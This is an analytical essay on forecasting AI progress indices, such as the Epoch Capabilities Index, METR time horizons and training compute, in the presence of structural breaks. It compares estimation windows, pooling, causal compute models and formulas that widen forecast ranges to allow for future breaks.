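Including even twenty outdated observations improves a forecast after a small shift, but every old observation makes it worse after a large one. Pesaran and Timmermann proved more generally that the best window includes more old data if the break is small, if the series became noisier at the break, or if there are few observations since the break. AI series usually have few observations since their last break.

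Forecasters know neither the date nor the size of the break. One way to handle this is cross-validation, in which the forecaster sets aside the latest quarter or so of the data, tries every possible starting date for the window, and picks the one that would have forecast the set-aside data best. Another is pooling, which averages the forecasts from all the windows. In 5,000 simulations of each of several kinds of break, Pesaran and Timmermann found that no method was always the most accurate. Pooling that ignored the break date did best after one small break, while estimating the date and then choosing the window did best after large breaks. When there was no break, pooling and cross-validation reduced accuracy by only two or three percent.

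Those simulations used samples of 100 and 200 observations. Even so, when a large break came at observation 75 of 100, the standard method for locating it placed it at observation 62 on average. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window. It also warns that, in the financial crisis, short windows contained none of the earlier turbulence. An AI forecaster who uses only data since September 2024 has a similar problem, because the frontier has not had a long slowdown since then.

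A forecaster can also pool forecasts from different methods. Pooling does little unless a break pushes the methods' errors in different directions. In the tests on Britain's 2008 recession, the pooled forecast never ranked first or second for accuracy.

In a recent experiment, forecast accuracy after a break depended heavily on which data a method used. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) generated monthly series of 144 observations, then copied each one and changed only its level, adding one large jump. They forecast the last 18 months with three methods. A rule that repeats the values from the year before the forecast was unaffected unless the jump fell in that year. A neural network that received only the 18 observations before the forecast did badly if the jump fell among them. Exponential smoothing, which uses the whole history but gives recent values more weight,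 lost a little accuracy when the jump came at least six months before the forecast. When the jump came exactly six months before, it did far better than the other two methods.

### Five forecasts made in April 2025

The 2024 break in the ECI can be used to compare forecasts on AI data. Suppose that on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, someone forecast the record ECI score as of 9 June 2026, almost 14 months later. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, o3 has a score of 147.1 and the record on 9 June 2026 is 162.5.

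| Method | Assumed growth, points a year | Forecast | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old line for non-reasoning models | 6.4 | 143.7 | −18.8 |
| Latest score plus the old slope (intercept correction) | 6.4 | 154.4 | −8.1 |
| One line through all nine records since March 2023 | 11.4 | 156.3 | −6.2 |
| Line through the four reasoning records | 15.6 | 164.5 | +2.0 |
| Latest score plus the growth rate of the last step | 55 | 211 | +48 |

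The old line's forecast for June 2026 is lower than the record already set in April 2025. Intercept correction removes more than half of the error, and the rest comes from keeping the old slope. The line through all nine records adapts only partly, because five of them predate the break. The line through the reasoning records gives a close forecast.

The last forecast is absurd, and noise alone explains it. The method takes the 2.4-point gain from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to OpenAI's o3, which came 16 days later, and repeats it 26 times. If scores scatter around the trend by about 1.2 points, as the later reasoning records did, the method's typical error is about 45 points. The result depends almost entirely on the day chosen. Two weeks earlier, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the latest record, the same method would have given 152.8.

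The table repeats the forecast with growth averaged over longer periods, which makes the method usable. The typical error from noise is calculated with the same 1.2-point scatter in each score and does not include error from a change in the trend.

| Growth measured since | Points a year | Forecast | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 days | 55 | 211 | 45 |
| o1, 4 months | 13 | 162.4 | 7 |
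| o1-mini, 7 months | 18 | 167.3 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10 months | 21 | 170.9 | 4 |
| GPT-4, 25 months | 10 | 158.5 | 2 |

The four-month average comes within 0.1 point of the outcome by luck, since the method's typical error is 7 points. The forecast in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet row is wrong for a different reason. Its window starts just before the first reasoning models, so it treats their one-time jump in level as growth. OpenAI's 2018 trend for training compute had the same fault. The longest window has the least noise, but 18 of its 25 months came before the first reasoning models, when the index was rising slowly.

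Pooling forecasts from different windows does reasonably well here. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two or three times as many observations as coefficients, so a line with two coefficients needs at least four records. Fitting a separate line to the last four records, the last five, and so on up to all nine gives forecasts between 156 and 169. Their average is 166.1, which is 3.6 points too high. The best single window has a smaller error, but the forecaster would have had to know which window that was.

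A forecaster should therefore update the forecast with the newest data but measure the growth rate over at least several months. In forecasts a year or more ahead, errors in the growth rate matter most, and a rate measured over a few weeks is mostly noise.

This comparison relies on hindsight. The scores are those of September 2026, and Epoch AI has since revised some of the values that a forecaster would have used in 2025. The nonreasoning and reasoning lines also depend on sorting the models into two groups. People knew in April 2025 that reasoning models were different, but they could not have known that these models would stay on one straight line for another year. We also know that there was a break, which favours methods that adapt. With only four records, the textbook 95% range around the forecast of 164.5 runs from 146 to 183, which includes three of the five forecasts in the table,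 and the lowest is only just outside it.

When the trend was steady, adapting made the forecast less accurate. From the nine reasoning records available on 11 December 2025, a fitted line gives a forecast of 160.7 for 9 June 2026, and extending the growth rate of the last step gives 170.8. The line misses by 2 points and the more adaptive method by 8.

None of the methods would have predicted Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026. In June, both the fitted line and a line with the same slope starting from the latest record would have given 168, and extending the growth rate of the last step would have given 165. If this was a break, the forecaster could start to adapt only after it happened.

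### Would a model of the causes do better?

A trend line reflects a change only after the change has affected the series. A causal model should respond sooner, because it connects the series to its causes. The most developed attempt at one for AI is Whitfill and colleagues' November 2025 model, which links METR's time horizons to compute.

They write the time horizon Y as some function of A × C, where C is training compute and A measures how efficiently algorithms use it. Compute for experiments, E, improves the algorithms according to an equation that economists use for research in general:

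dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

With a positive β, each further percentage improvement takes more experiments than the last. A steady rate of improvement therefore needs steadily growing compute, and in the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute for experiments and training grow at the same rate, the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, so that

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

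They estimated the ratio from OpenAI's record since 2018, partly using its tax filings. They assumed that spending keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after OpenAI's projections end in 2030. The projected slowdown from about 2028 delays a one-month time horizon by four years at 50% reliability, from 2029 to 2033, and by seven years at 80%.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because the slower growth applies to more of the path. If growth falls from g to g* at date s, a milestone that the old trend puts at date t arrives later by

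(t − s) × (g/g* − 1)

When growth halves, a milestone due one year after the slowdown began comes a year late, and one due four years after comes four years late. If the milestone was originally due one to two years after the slowdown began, the four-year delay at 50% reliability requires growth to fall to between a fifth and a third of its earlier rate.

The weak point is the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues fixed it at its average for 2018 to 2025, but horizons have since grown much faster without a matching rise in compute. If compute growth halves, the model lengthens a doubling time of seven months to 14 months. Starting instead from METR's trend since 2024, which doubles every 89 days, it gives about six months, so progress after the slowdown would still be faster than the original seven-month trend. The choice of past trend changes the result by a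 factor of about 2.4, more than the factor of 2 from halving compute growth.

### The case for the straight line

Some forecasters think that adding compute to the model makes forecasts worse. They accept that a collapse in investment, or AI that greatly speeds up research, would break the trend. Otherwise, they expect a straight line against calendar time to do better than a model that includes investment. Their main example is Moore's law. Up to 2010, progress in chips followed calendar time slightly more closely than cumulative investment, and it followed annual revenue and investment less closely than either. On this view, someone in 1990 who forecast chip progress from investment would have done worse than someone who extended the trend line. They suggest this is because many forces push the trend up or down, such as ideas getting harder to find and better chips helping engineers design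 the next ones, and these roughly cancel unless one becomes very large.

One objection is that if a large fall in investment breaks the trend, a moderate fall should at least bend it. Chips may also be the wrong comparison. Manufacturers learn to make chips more cheaply by making more of them, while a model's ability depends more directly on the compute that went into it. A closer fit up to 2010 is also weak evidence of what happens when investment departs from its trend, because cumulative investment rose steadily with time for most of that period. The defender of the trend line who made the chip comparison thinks investment would have predicted better after 2010, but only because companies cut their investment as Moore's law faded.

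The dispute therefore depends on whether compute growth changes enough for the two methods to give different forecasts. If growth slipped from 5× to 4× a year, the logarithmic rate would fall by only 14%. By Whitfill and colleagues' equation, a seven-month doubling time would become about eight months, and forecasters would need years of data to notice. A fall to 2× would reduce the rate by 57% and stretch the doubling time to more than 16 months. The straight-line forecast would then soon be badly wrong, unless better algorithms made up for the slower growth in compute.

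Epoch AI also published Erdil (2025), *What AI can currently do is not the story*, which makes a very different objection to trend lines. Erdil argues that they are reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent but fail for tasks it can't do at all. He quotes a 2013 study's assumption that a computer could take over a task only if a programmer could write out its rules, and points to the later idea that AI was essentially a prediction machine. Both descriptions suited the AI of their time but missed what came next. A 2016 list of what AI could do also left out programming and mathematics. Erdil expects forecasters who extend present abilities to underestimate AI badly over ten years.

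Erdil prefers to start from the difficulty of a task, with the human brain as proof of what is possible. The brain uses roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first thirty years of life. Leading AI models already train with more than that, but developers lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and developers have used at most about 10³⁰ in total. If the amount needed is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude in between, and total compute grows 1,000-fold by 2030, developers would cover 3 of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude and have a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. Erdil halves this to 10% because of doubts about the method, but considers 10% too low.

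The evidence is better for his criticism than for his alternative. Any index built from test scores leaves out tasks that every model fails, because those tasks don't distinguish between models. His alternative is weaker because the evolutionary bound is so high that the calculation is compatible with almost any date, and the 1,000-fold rise in compute is itself a trend line. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which Erdil cites, has the same structure, since it combines an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law. Both forecasts therefore depend on the trend in compute continuing.

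Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a useful case because she published it and then criticised it. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on Planned Obsolescence, she says her median for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By February, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

Cotra's mistake seems to have been her choice of estimation window. On METR's old tasks, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes in late November 2025. If the horizon keeps doubling every 196 days, as it has since 2019, it will reach 20 hours at the end of 2026. If it doubles every 109 days, as it has since 2024, it will reach 62 hours. Cotra knew that growth might have sped up, but her median was close to 20 hours and her 80th percentile was well below 62. Averaging the two growth rates would have given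 about 35 hours.

METR can't determine how wrong she was, because its task suite doesn't reliably measure horizons that long. Besides the headline estimate, she cites 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guesses that horizons will pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone can measure them.

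Cotra also gives a causal reason to expect another bend in the trend. A one-hour programming task is hard to divide among several people, but a project of several months mostly consists of smaller tasks that a team can do in parallel. An AI system that can do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up, and its measured horizon would rise sharply. She doubts that this will work fully, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. A model based on compute would miss such a change.

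### Why causes may not be enough

In Hendry's work, neither causal models nor naive extrapolation always forecast better. When the process behind a series stays the same, a model with the right causes forecasts better than one without them. This no longer holds after a location shift, a change in the series' mean, because the causal model still uses the old mean, while a naive rule that starts from the latest observation already reflects some of the shift. A forecaster who is right about what drives AI progress can therefore be less accurate than someone who extrapolates the latest growth rate.

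In the tests on Britain's 2008 recession, though, differenced causal models generally beat the naive rules. An AI forecaster could similarly start from the latest record and the past year's growth, and use a causal model only to adjust that growth for an expected change in compute. If ECI growth is 14.2 points a year and an extra unit of ln(compute) adds 4 to 6.5 points, a fall in compute growth from 5× to 2.5× lowers ECI growth by 2.8 to 4.5 points, to between 9.7 and 11.4 points a year. This estimate includes only the direct effect of compute, not any slowdown in algorithms. An unexplained rise in the level of the index, such as the one in 2024, wouldn't spoil the forecast, because the starting point already includes it.

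### Six conditions for forecasting a break

Robust devices work only after a break, so avoiding errors when the break happens requires forecasting the break itself. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions that a forecaster must meet to do this. They distinguish normal forces, which move a series in ordinary times, from break drivers, such as new laws, wars and natural disasters. For AI, normal forces would include the yearly growth of compute, and break drivers might include export controls on chips, a financial crisis or a new training method. The table applies the conditions to a slowdown in compute growth and to a new method like the one behind reasoning models.

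| Condition | Slower compute growth | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| The break is predictable | Yes, to within several years | Rarely |
| Relevant information exists | Yes: chip orders, power, construction, budgets | Yes, mostly inside the developers |
| The forecaster has it in time | Partly | Usually only after release |
| The model uses that information | Whitfill and colleagues' model does, trend lines don't | No |
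| The forecaster can choose and estimate the model beforehand | Doubtful, with few past slowdowns to learn from | No |
| The forecast is accurate enough to be useful | Good on direction, poor on date and size | No |

A compute slowdown meets the early conditions fairly well. Power, chips and money limit how long the present growth can last, and large data centres take about two years to build, so outsiders can see some of the constraint coming. The fifth condition is much harder to meet, because nobody has observed a long compute slowdown while developers were also scaling up reinforcement learning and using AI to do research. We therefore have no data on how capability would respond. The fit across Llama and Qwen models of different sizes helps only partly, because those comparisons hold the algorithms fixed.

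The arrival of reasoning models does not meet the third condition. OpenAI's staff must have known before September 2024 that they had a new kind of model, but outsiders didn't have its scores. Insiders would still have had to judge whether it was one good model or the start of a faster trend. Someone could have expected a surprise, as Erdil does in saying that we should expect many discontinuities over the next decade, but that expectation wouldn't have given them its date or size.

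Access to unreleased models can change this. METR's assessment of Anthropic, only days old when Claude Fable 5.2 came out, found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen about 29 points a year since October 2025. Growth at that rate from the June record of 162.5 gives 174.5 for 9 November, almost exactly the actual score. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's data included unreleased models and so may have reflected the model being forecast, and because Anthropic's index is not identical to Epoch AI's. But it suggests that outside evaluators with regular access could give several months' notice of a break that ordinary forecasters would see only after release.

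Because forecasters will probably miss most breaks, *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* also considers the more modest aim of modelling a break while it is under way. The forecaster still has to assume a shape for the change and has few observations to check it against. Hendry and his co-authors found that, after a location shift, this approach was not much better than a robust device. For the ECI after November 2026, the forecaster would have to choose between a jump and a steeper slope, and the scores so far fit both.

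## How much should the possibility of breaks widen an AI forecast?

Forecasters can rarely predict a break, but they can widen a forecast's range to allow for one. Published ranges for AI trends often don't. Epoch AI, for example, gives a 90% prediction interval for the ECI up to January 2027. It refitted the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index, added the usual scatter of models around each line, and took the 5th and 95th percentiles. The slope varies between refits, so the interval allows for error in measuring the trend. But it doesn't account for a new break, because the slope stays constant within each refit.

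### Breaks inside the forecast period

*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) builds the risk of new breaks into the forecast itself. It divides the past of a series into regimes, the stretches between breaks, and treats each regime's coefficients as a draw from one common distribution. The more the coefficients have varied between past regimes, the wider the range of possibilities the forecast has to cover. The method also estimates how long regimes tend to last, which gives the probability of no break, one break, two breaks and so on before the target date. A forecaster can then draw new coefficients for each new regime and average the forecasts, weighted by those probabilities.

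In the 2004 working-paper version, Pesaran and colleagues tested this on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks in monthly data from 1947 to 1997, about one every eight years, and then forecast the next 60 months. Their forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole sample and 2.00 for one fitted to the last five years. In 2001 and 2002, after rates had started to fall sharply, about two thirds of the actual rates were in the extreme tails of the forecast that assumed no new breaks, and none were in the tails of the forecast that allowed for them. But all 60 forecasts started from December 1997, so this amounts to one test, and its result depends largely on that fall in rates.

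*The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) made a larger comparison, testing several models of this kind against simpler ones on 60 series. Breaks mattered for most of the series, but no method was best throughout. The models with breaks usually had smaller typical errors, but the models without breaks often scored better on the whole forecast distribution. A model that allows for breaks can therefore improve the central forecast without producing a more accurate range.

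### A formula for the added error

AI series have too few regimes for the full method, but a simpler version needs only two inputs. Suppose breaks arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each changes the slope by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. A break that comes u years into the forecast has h − u years left to act, so a slope change of δ moves the level at horizon h by δ × (h − u). The chance of a break in a short interval du is λ du, so that interval adds λs²(h − u)² du to the variance. Summing over the whole forecast period gives

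added variance = λs² × ∫₀ʰ (h − u)² du = λs²h³/3

The added standard deviation grows with h to the power 1.5, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 2.8.

If slope changes average m instead of zero, the central forecast moves as well:

shift in the centre = λm × ∫₀ʰ (h − u) du = λmh²/2

and s² + m² replaces s² in the variance. A break can also make the level jump, as the ECI did in 2024. Jumps of typical size j add λj²h to the variance. That term grows more slowly than the slope term, so it matters most in short forecasts.

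### Two worked cases

The inputs here are illustrative. For the ECI, they are λ = 0.3, or about one break every three years, and s = 8 points a year, about the size of the 2024 change. The added variance is 6.4h³. In the table, the fourth column extends the edges of Epoch AI's interval along their current paths after January 2027, and the last column adds the variance from breaks.

| Years after June 2026 | Added standard deviation, points | In months of progress | Epoch AI's 90% range, extended | 90% range with breaks |
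|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Under 1 | ±5 | ±5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | ±6 | ±7 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 6 | ±8 | ±14 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 11 | ±10 | ±24 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 24 | ±14 | ±49 |

The trend line reaches 204 in June 2029. Without breaks, the 90% range for that date is roughly 194 to 214, and with them it is 180 to 228. There is still a 41% chance of no break in those three years, so the distribution has a tall peak near the line and long tails. (Epoch AI's real interval is lopsided. For 1 January 2027 it runs from 166.2 to 176.4 around a central value of 170.0, and the table treats it as symmetrical.)

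On 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, just above the interval's upper edge of 173.9. Allowing for changes in slope would have raised the edge by only about 0.1 points, because five months is too short for a new slope to have much effect. Allowing for jumps of 4.7 points, the size of the one in 2024, would have raised it to about 174.6. For forecasts of less than a year, allowing for jumps is therefore more important than allowing for changes in slope.

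With λ = 0.25 and s = 0.3 OOM a year for training compute, the added standard deviation after four years is √(0.25 × 0.09 × 64/3), or about 0.7 OOM. That is a factor of five, equal to one year of growth at the current rate of 5× a year. Four years at that rate multiplies compute by 625, and one standard deviation either side gives a range of about 130-fold to 3,100-fold.

The formula becomes less plausible over long periods. Each break shifts the slope from its current value, so after several breaks the slope can end up very far from anything observed. Pesaran and colleagues' method instead draws each new slope from the same distribution, which pulls it back toward the historical average. If that distribution is centred on today's slope with a standard deviation of 8, the three-year figure for the ECI is 11 points with their method and 13 with the formula. At ten years, the figures are 42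 and 80.

### Where could λ and s come from?

The ECI has had one well-supported break since March 2023, or 0.27 a year. But if breaks arrive at random, observing one in 3.7 years is compatible with any rate between about 0.007 and 1.5 a year at 95% confidence. Using more benchmarks narrows this range less than it seems to. Ho and colleagues point out that the 1.95× speed-up on their index is close to the 1.75× in METR's time horizons, but both measure the same event.

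Compute has a longer record, with two changes of slope and one jump since 2010, or about 0.19 breaks a year. That rate is inflated because the count starts in a year when the trend broke. Over the whole record since the 1950s, it is nearer 0.04. The changes of slope were large. Annual growth rose by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) around 2010, and annual growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has fallen by nearly 0.4 OOM since 2023.

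The dates of breaks are also uncertain, so the length of each regime is uncertain too. Casini and Perron report that when errors are correlated, the method with the most reliable confidence ranges for break dates can give a range that covers the entire sample, even if the break is very large. But uncertainty about the date can have a modest effect on the estimated slopes. When Jaffe and Sherburn treated the date of the break in research skill as known, their interval for the later doubling time narrowed only from 1.7–5.0 months to 2.3–4.8 months.

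Data on computer hardware go back decades. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) estimates how fast the cost of a computation fell on ordinary processors (CPUs) and on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that now do most AI work. The table gives the yearly fall in orders of magnitude (OOM). The combined column assumes that GPUs' share of computing grew 30% a year.

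| Period | CPUs | GPUs | Combined, with rapid GPU adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 0.19 | n/a | 0.20 |
| 2005–2015 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 2015–2022 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first slowdown has a known physical cause. Until about 2004, engineers could fit more transistors onto a chip without raising its power consumption. When that ended, heat almost completely stopped growth in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Chips kept improving because manufacturers added more processing cores, and progress in the cost of computing slowed only by half.

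The CPU slope fell by 54% and then by 84%, and the GPU slope by 43%. These falls are similar in size to the values of s in the two worked cases, which are 56% of the ECI's slope and 43% of the slope for compute. But Coyle and Hampton chose the break dates rather than estimating them, picking 2005 because of the power limit and 2015 to space the dates evenly, so their figures can't provide a value for λ. The second slowdown also nearly disappears in the combined column, where users moved quickly to GPUs, so whether the cost of computing had one break or two depends on which chips an analyst counts.

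Forecast errors from many technologies give a more direct check. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data on 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 with statistically significant improvement. For each past year, they measured the average improvement over the previous five yearly changes and extended it up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, for which the expected squared error is roughly

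K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes used. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate and the second from a badly measured slope. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this predicts, but a version in which part of each shock carries over into the next year matched them well.

These results are evidence against frequent breaks. If slopes kept changing, squared errors could grow faster than τ², but Farmer and Lafond found no strong sign of that. Forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that the slopes were fairly stable. They acknowledge that the data contain structural breaks, but conclude that these are neither large nor common enough to prevent forecasting.

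That evidence is not conclusive for AI. A slope estimated from five changes is so uncertain that its error could hide a moderate break term. Dropping the 13 technologies without significant improvement probably removed some whose progress had stopped. Even with those technologies excluded, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

The same data provide a rough check on the worked cases. Faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, so yearly shocks are best measured relative to yearly progress. That ratio was about one half for transistors and 0.84 for memory chips. If the ECI behaved like transistor costs, it would have shocks of about 7 points a year, which would accumulate to 12 points over three years even if the slope were known exactly. Training compute would have shocks of about 0.34 OOM a year, which would accumulate to 0.7 OOM over four years.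 Both totals are close to what the break formula gives. Using the memory-chip ratio would make them about three quarters larger. The match is partly luck, since training compute reflects spending as well as technology, but the check does not depend on any guess about AI breaks.

Tested forecasting methods can give very wide ranges, even for technologies with long records. Solar panel prices fell about 10% a year over the 33 years of price changes that Farmer and Lafond used, but they still found a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90% probability that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, a sixteenfold range.

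The weak evidence matters because the result depends strongly on the inputs, particularly s. The table gives the added standard deviation, in points, for the ECI at three years.

| | s = 4 | s = 8 | s = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| λ = 0.3 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| λ = 0.6 | 9 | 19 | 28 |

### Will the next break be up or down?

For compute, the limits on chips, power and money all point to slower growth. According to the Epoch AI dashboard, the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is a 2.5-fold rise in 14 months, while the trend in training compute implies a 6.6-fold rise over the same period. Developers can spread a run over several sites or train for longer, so training compute can grow faster than the largest data centre. But for training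 compute to stay on trend, the largest run's share of new chips would still have to double every year.

The upper half of the symmetrical range for compute is therefore hard to believe. If breaks lower the slope by 0.2 OOM a year on average, the centre of the four-year forecast falls by 0.25 × 0.2 × 16/2 = 0.4 OOM, from 625-fold growth to about 250-fold. A constant break rate is also doubtful here. OpenAI's spending projections, which Whitfill and colleagues used, put the slowdown around 2028, so a break is more likely then than next month. A slowdown in 2028 would have little effect on a forecast for early 2029.

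For capability, the direction of a break is much less clear. A compute slowdown would probably lower the slope, but the ECI's one well-supported break was upward, as was the break Jaffe and Sherburn found in research skill. METR also concluded in October 2026 that AI assistance was speeding up Anthropic's research. With λ = 0.3, an average slope change of +3 or −3 points a year per break shifts the central forecast in that direction by 4 points at three years and 11 at five.

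Even if slowdowns and speed-ups cancel on average, the forecast range can be lopsided. Suppose slowdowns of 6 points a year arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, and speed-ups of 12 points a year, perhaps from AI doing more of the research, arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year. The average change is zero, so the mean forecast stays on the trend line. Three years ahead, the index would be below the line in more than a third of cases and above it in less than a quarter, but the 90% range from breaks alone would run from 19 points below the line to 29 above it.

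### From a range of scores to a range of dates

Dividing the 13-point standard deviation by the slope gives a rough error of 11 months in the date when the ECI reaches 204. The real error is larger on the late side, because a slowdown delays the date by more than an equal speed-up brings it forward.

The table gives the approximate chance that the record will have passed the threshold by each date, based on Epoch AI's extended interval with and without symmetrical breaks.

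| Date | No new breaks | λ = 0.3, s = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | Under 1% | 4% |
| December 2028 | 10% | 19% |
| June 2029 | 50% | 50% |
| June 2030 | 97% | 82% |
| June 2031 | Over 99% | 87% |

Allowing for breaks leaves the median date unchanged, because the slope changes in this case are symmetrical, but it has a large effect on the late side of the forecast, where its effect is greatest. It raises the chance of a wait beyond June 2031 from practically zero to about one in eight. Someone planning for the threshold needs that figure at least as much as the median date.

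Extrapolation over a year or less remains useful. With λ = 0.3 breaks per year, there is a 74% chance of no break within 12 months, and any break that does occur has little time to change the level. The 90% range widens only from ±6 to ±7 points, or somewhat more if jumps are included. After about 17 months, breaks add as much uncertainty as Epoch AI's interval already contains, and beyond two years the width depends mainly on the values assumed for λ and s.

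Pesaran and colleagues expect a forecast that ignores new breaks to do well if the current regime has lasted long enough to measure its slope and the forecast period is too short for a new break to be likely. AI forecasts can meet the second condition, but the ECI's current regime is only about two years old and may have ended in November. Revising the forecast often, with robust devices that adapt after a break, limits the error. If a forecaster updates the line every six months, slope changes add less than one point of error to each six-month forecast, compared with 13 points for a three-year forecast that is not revised.
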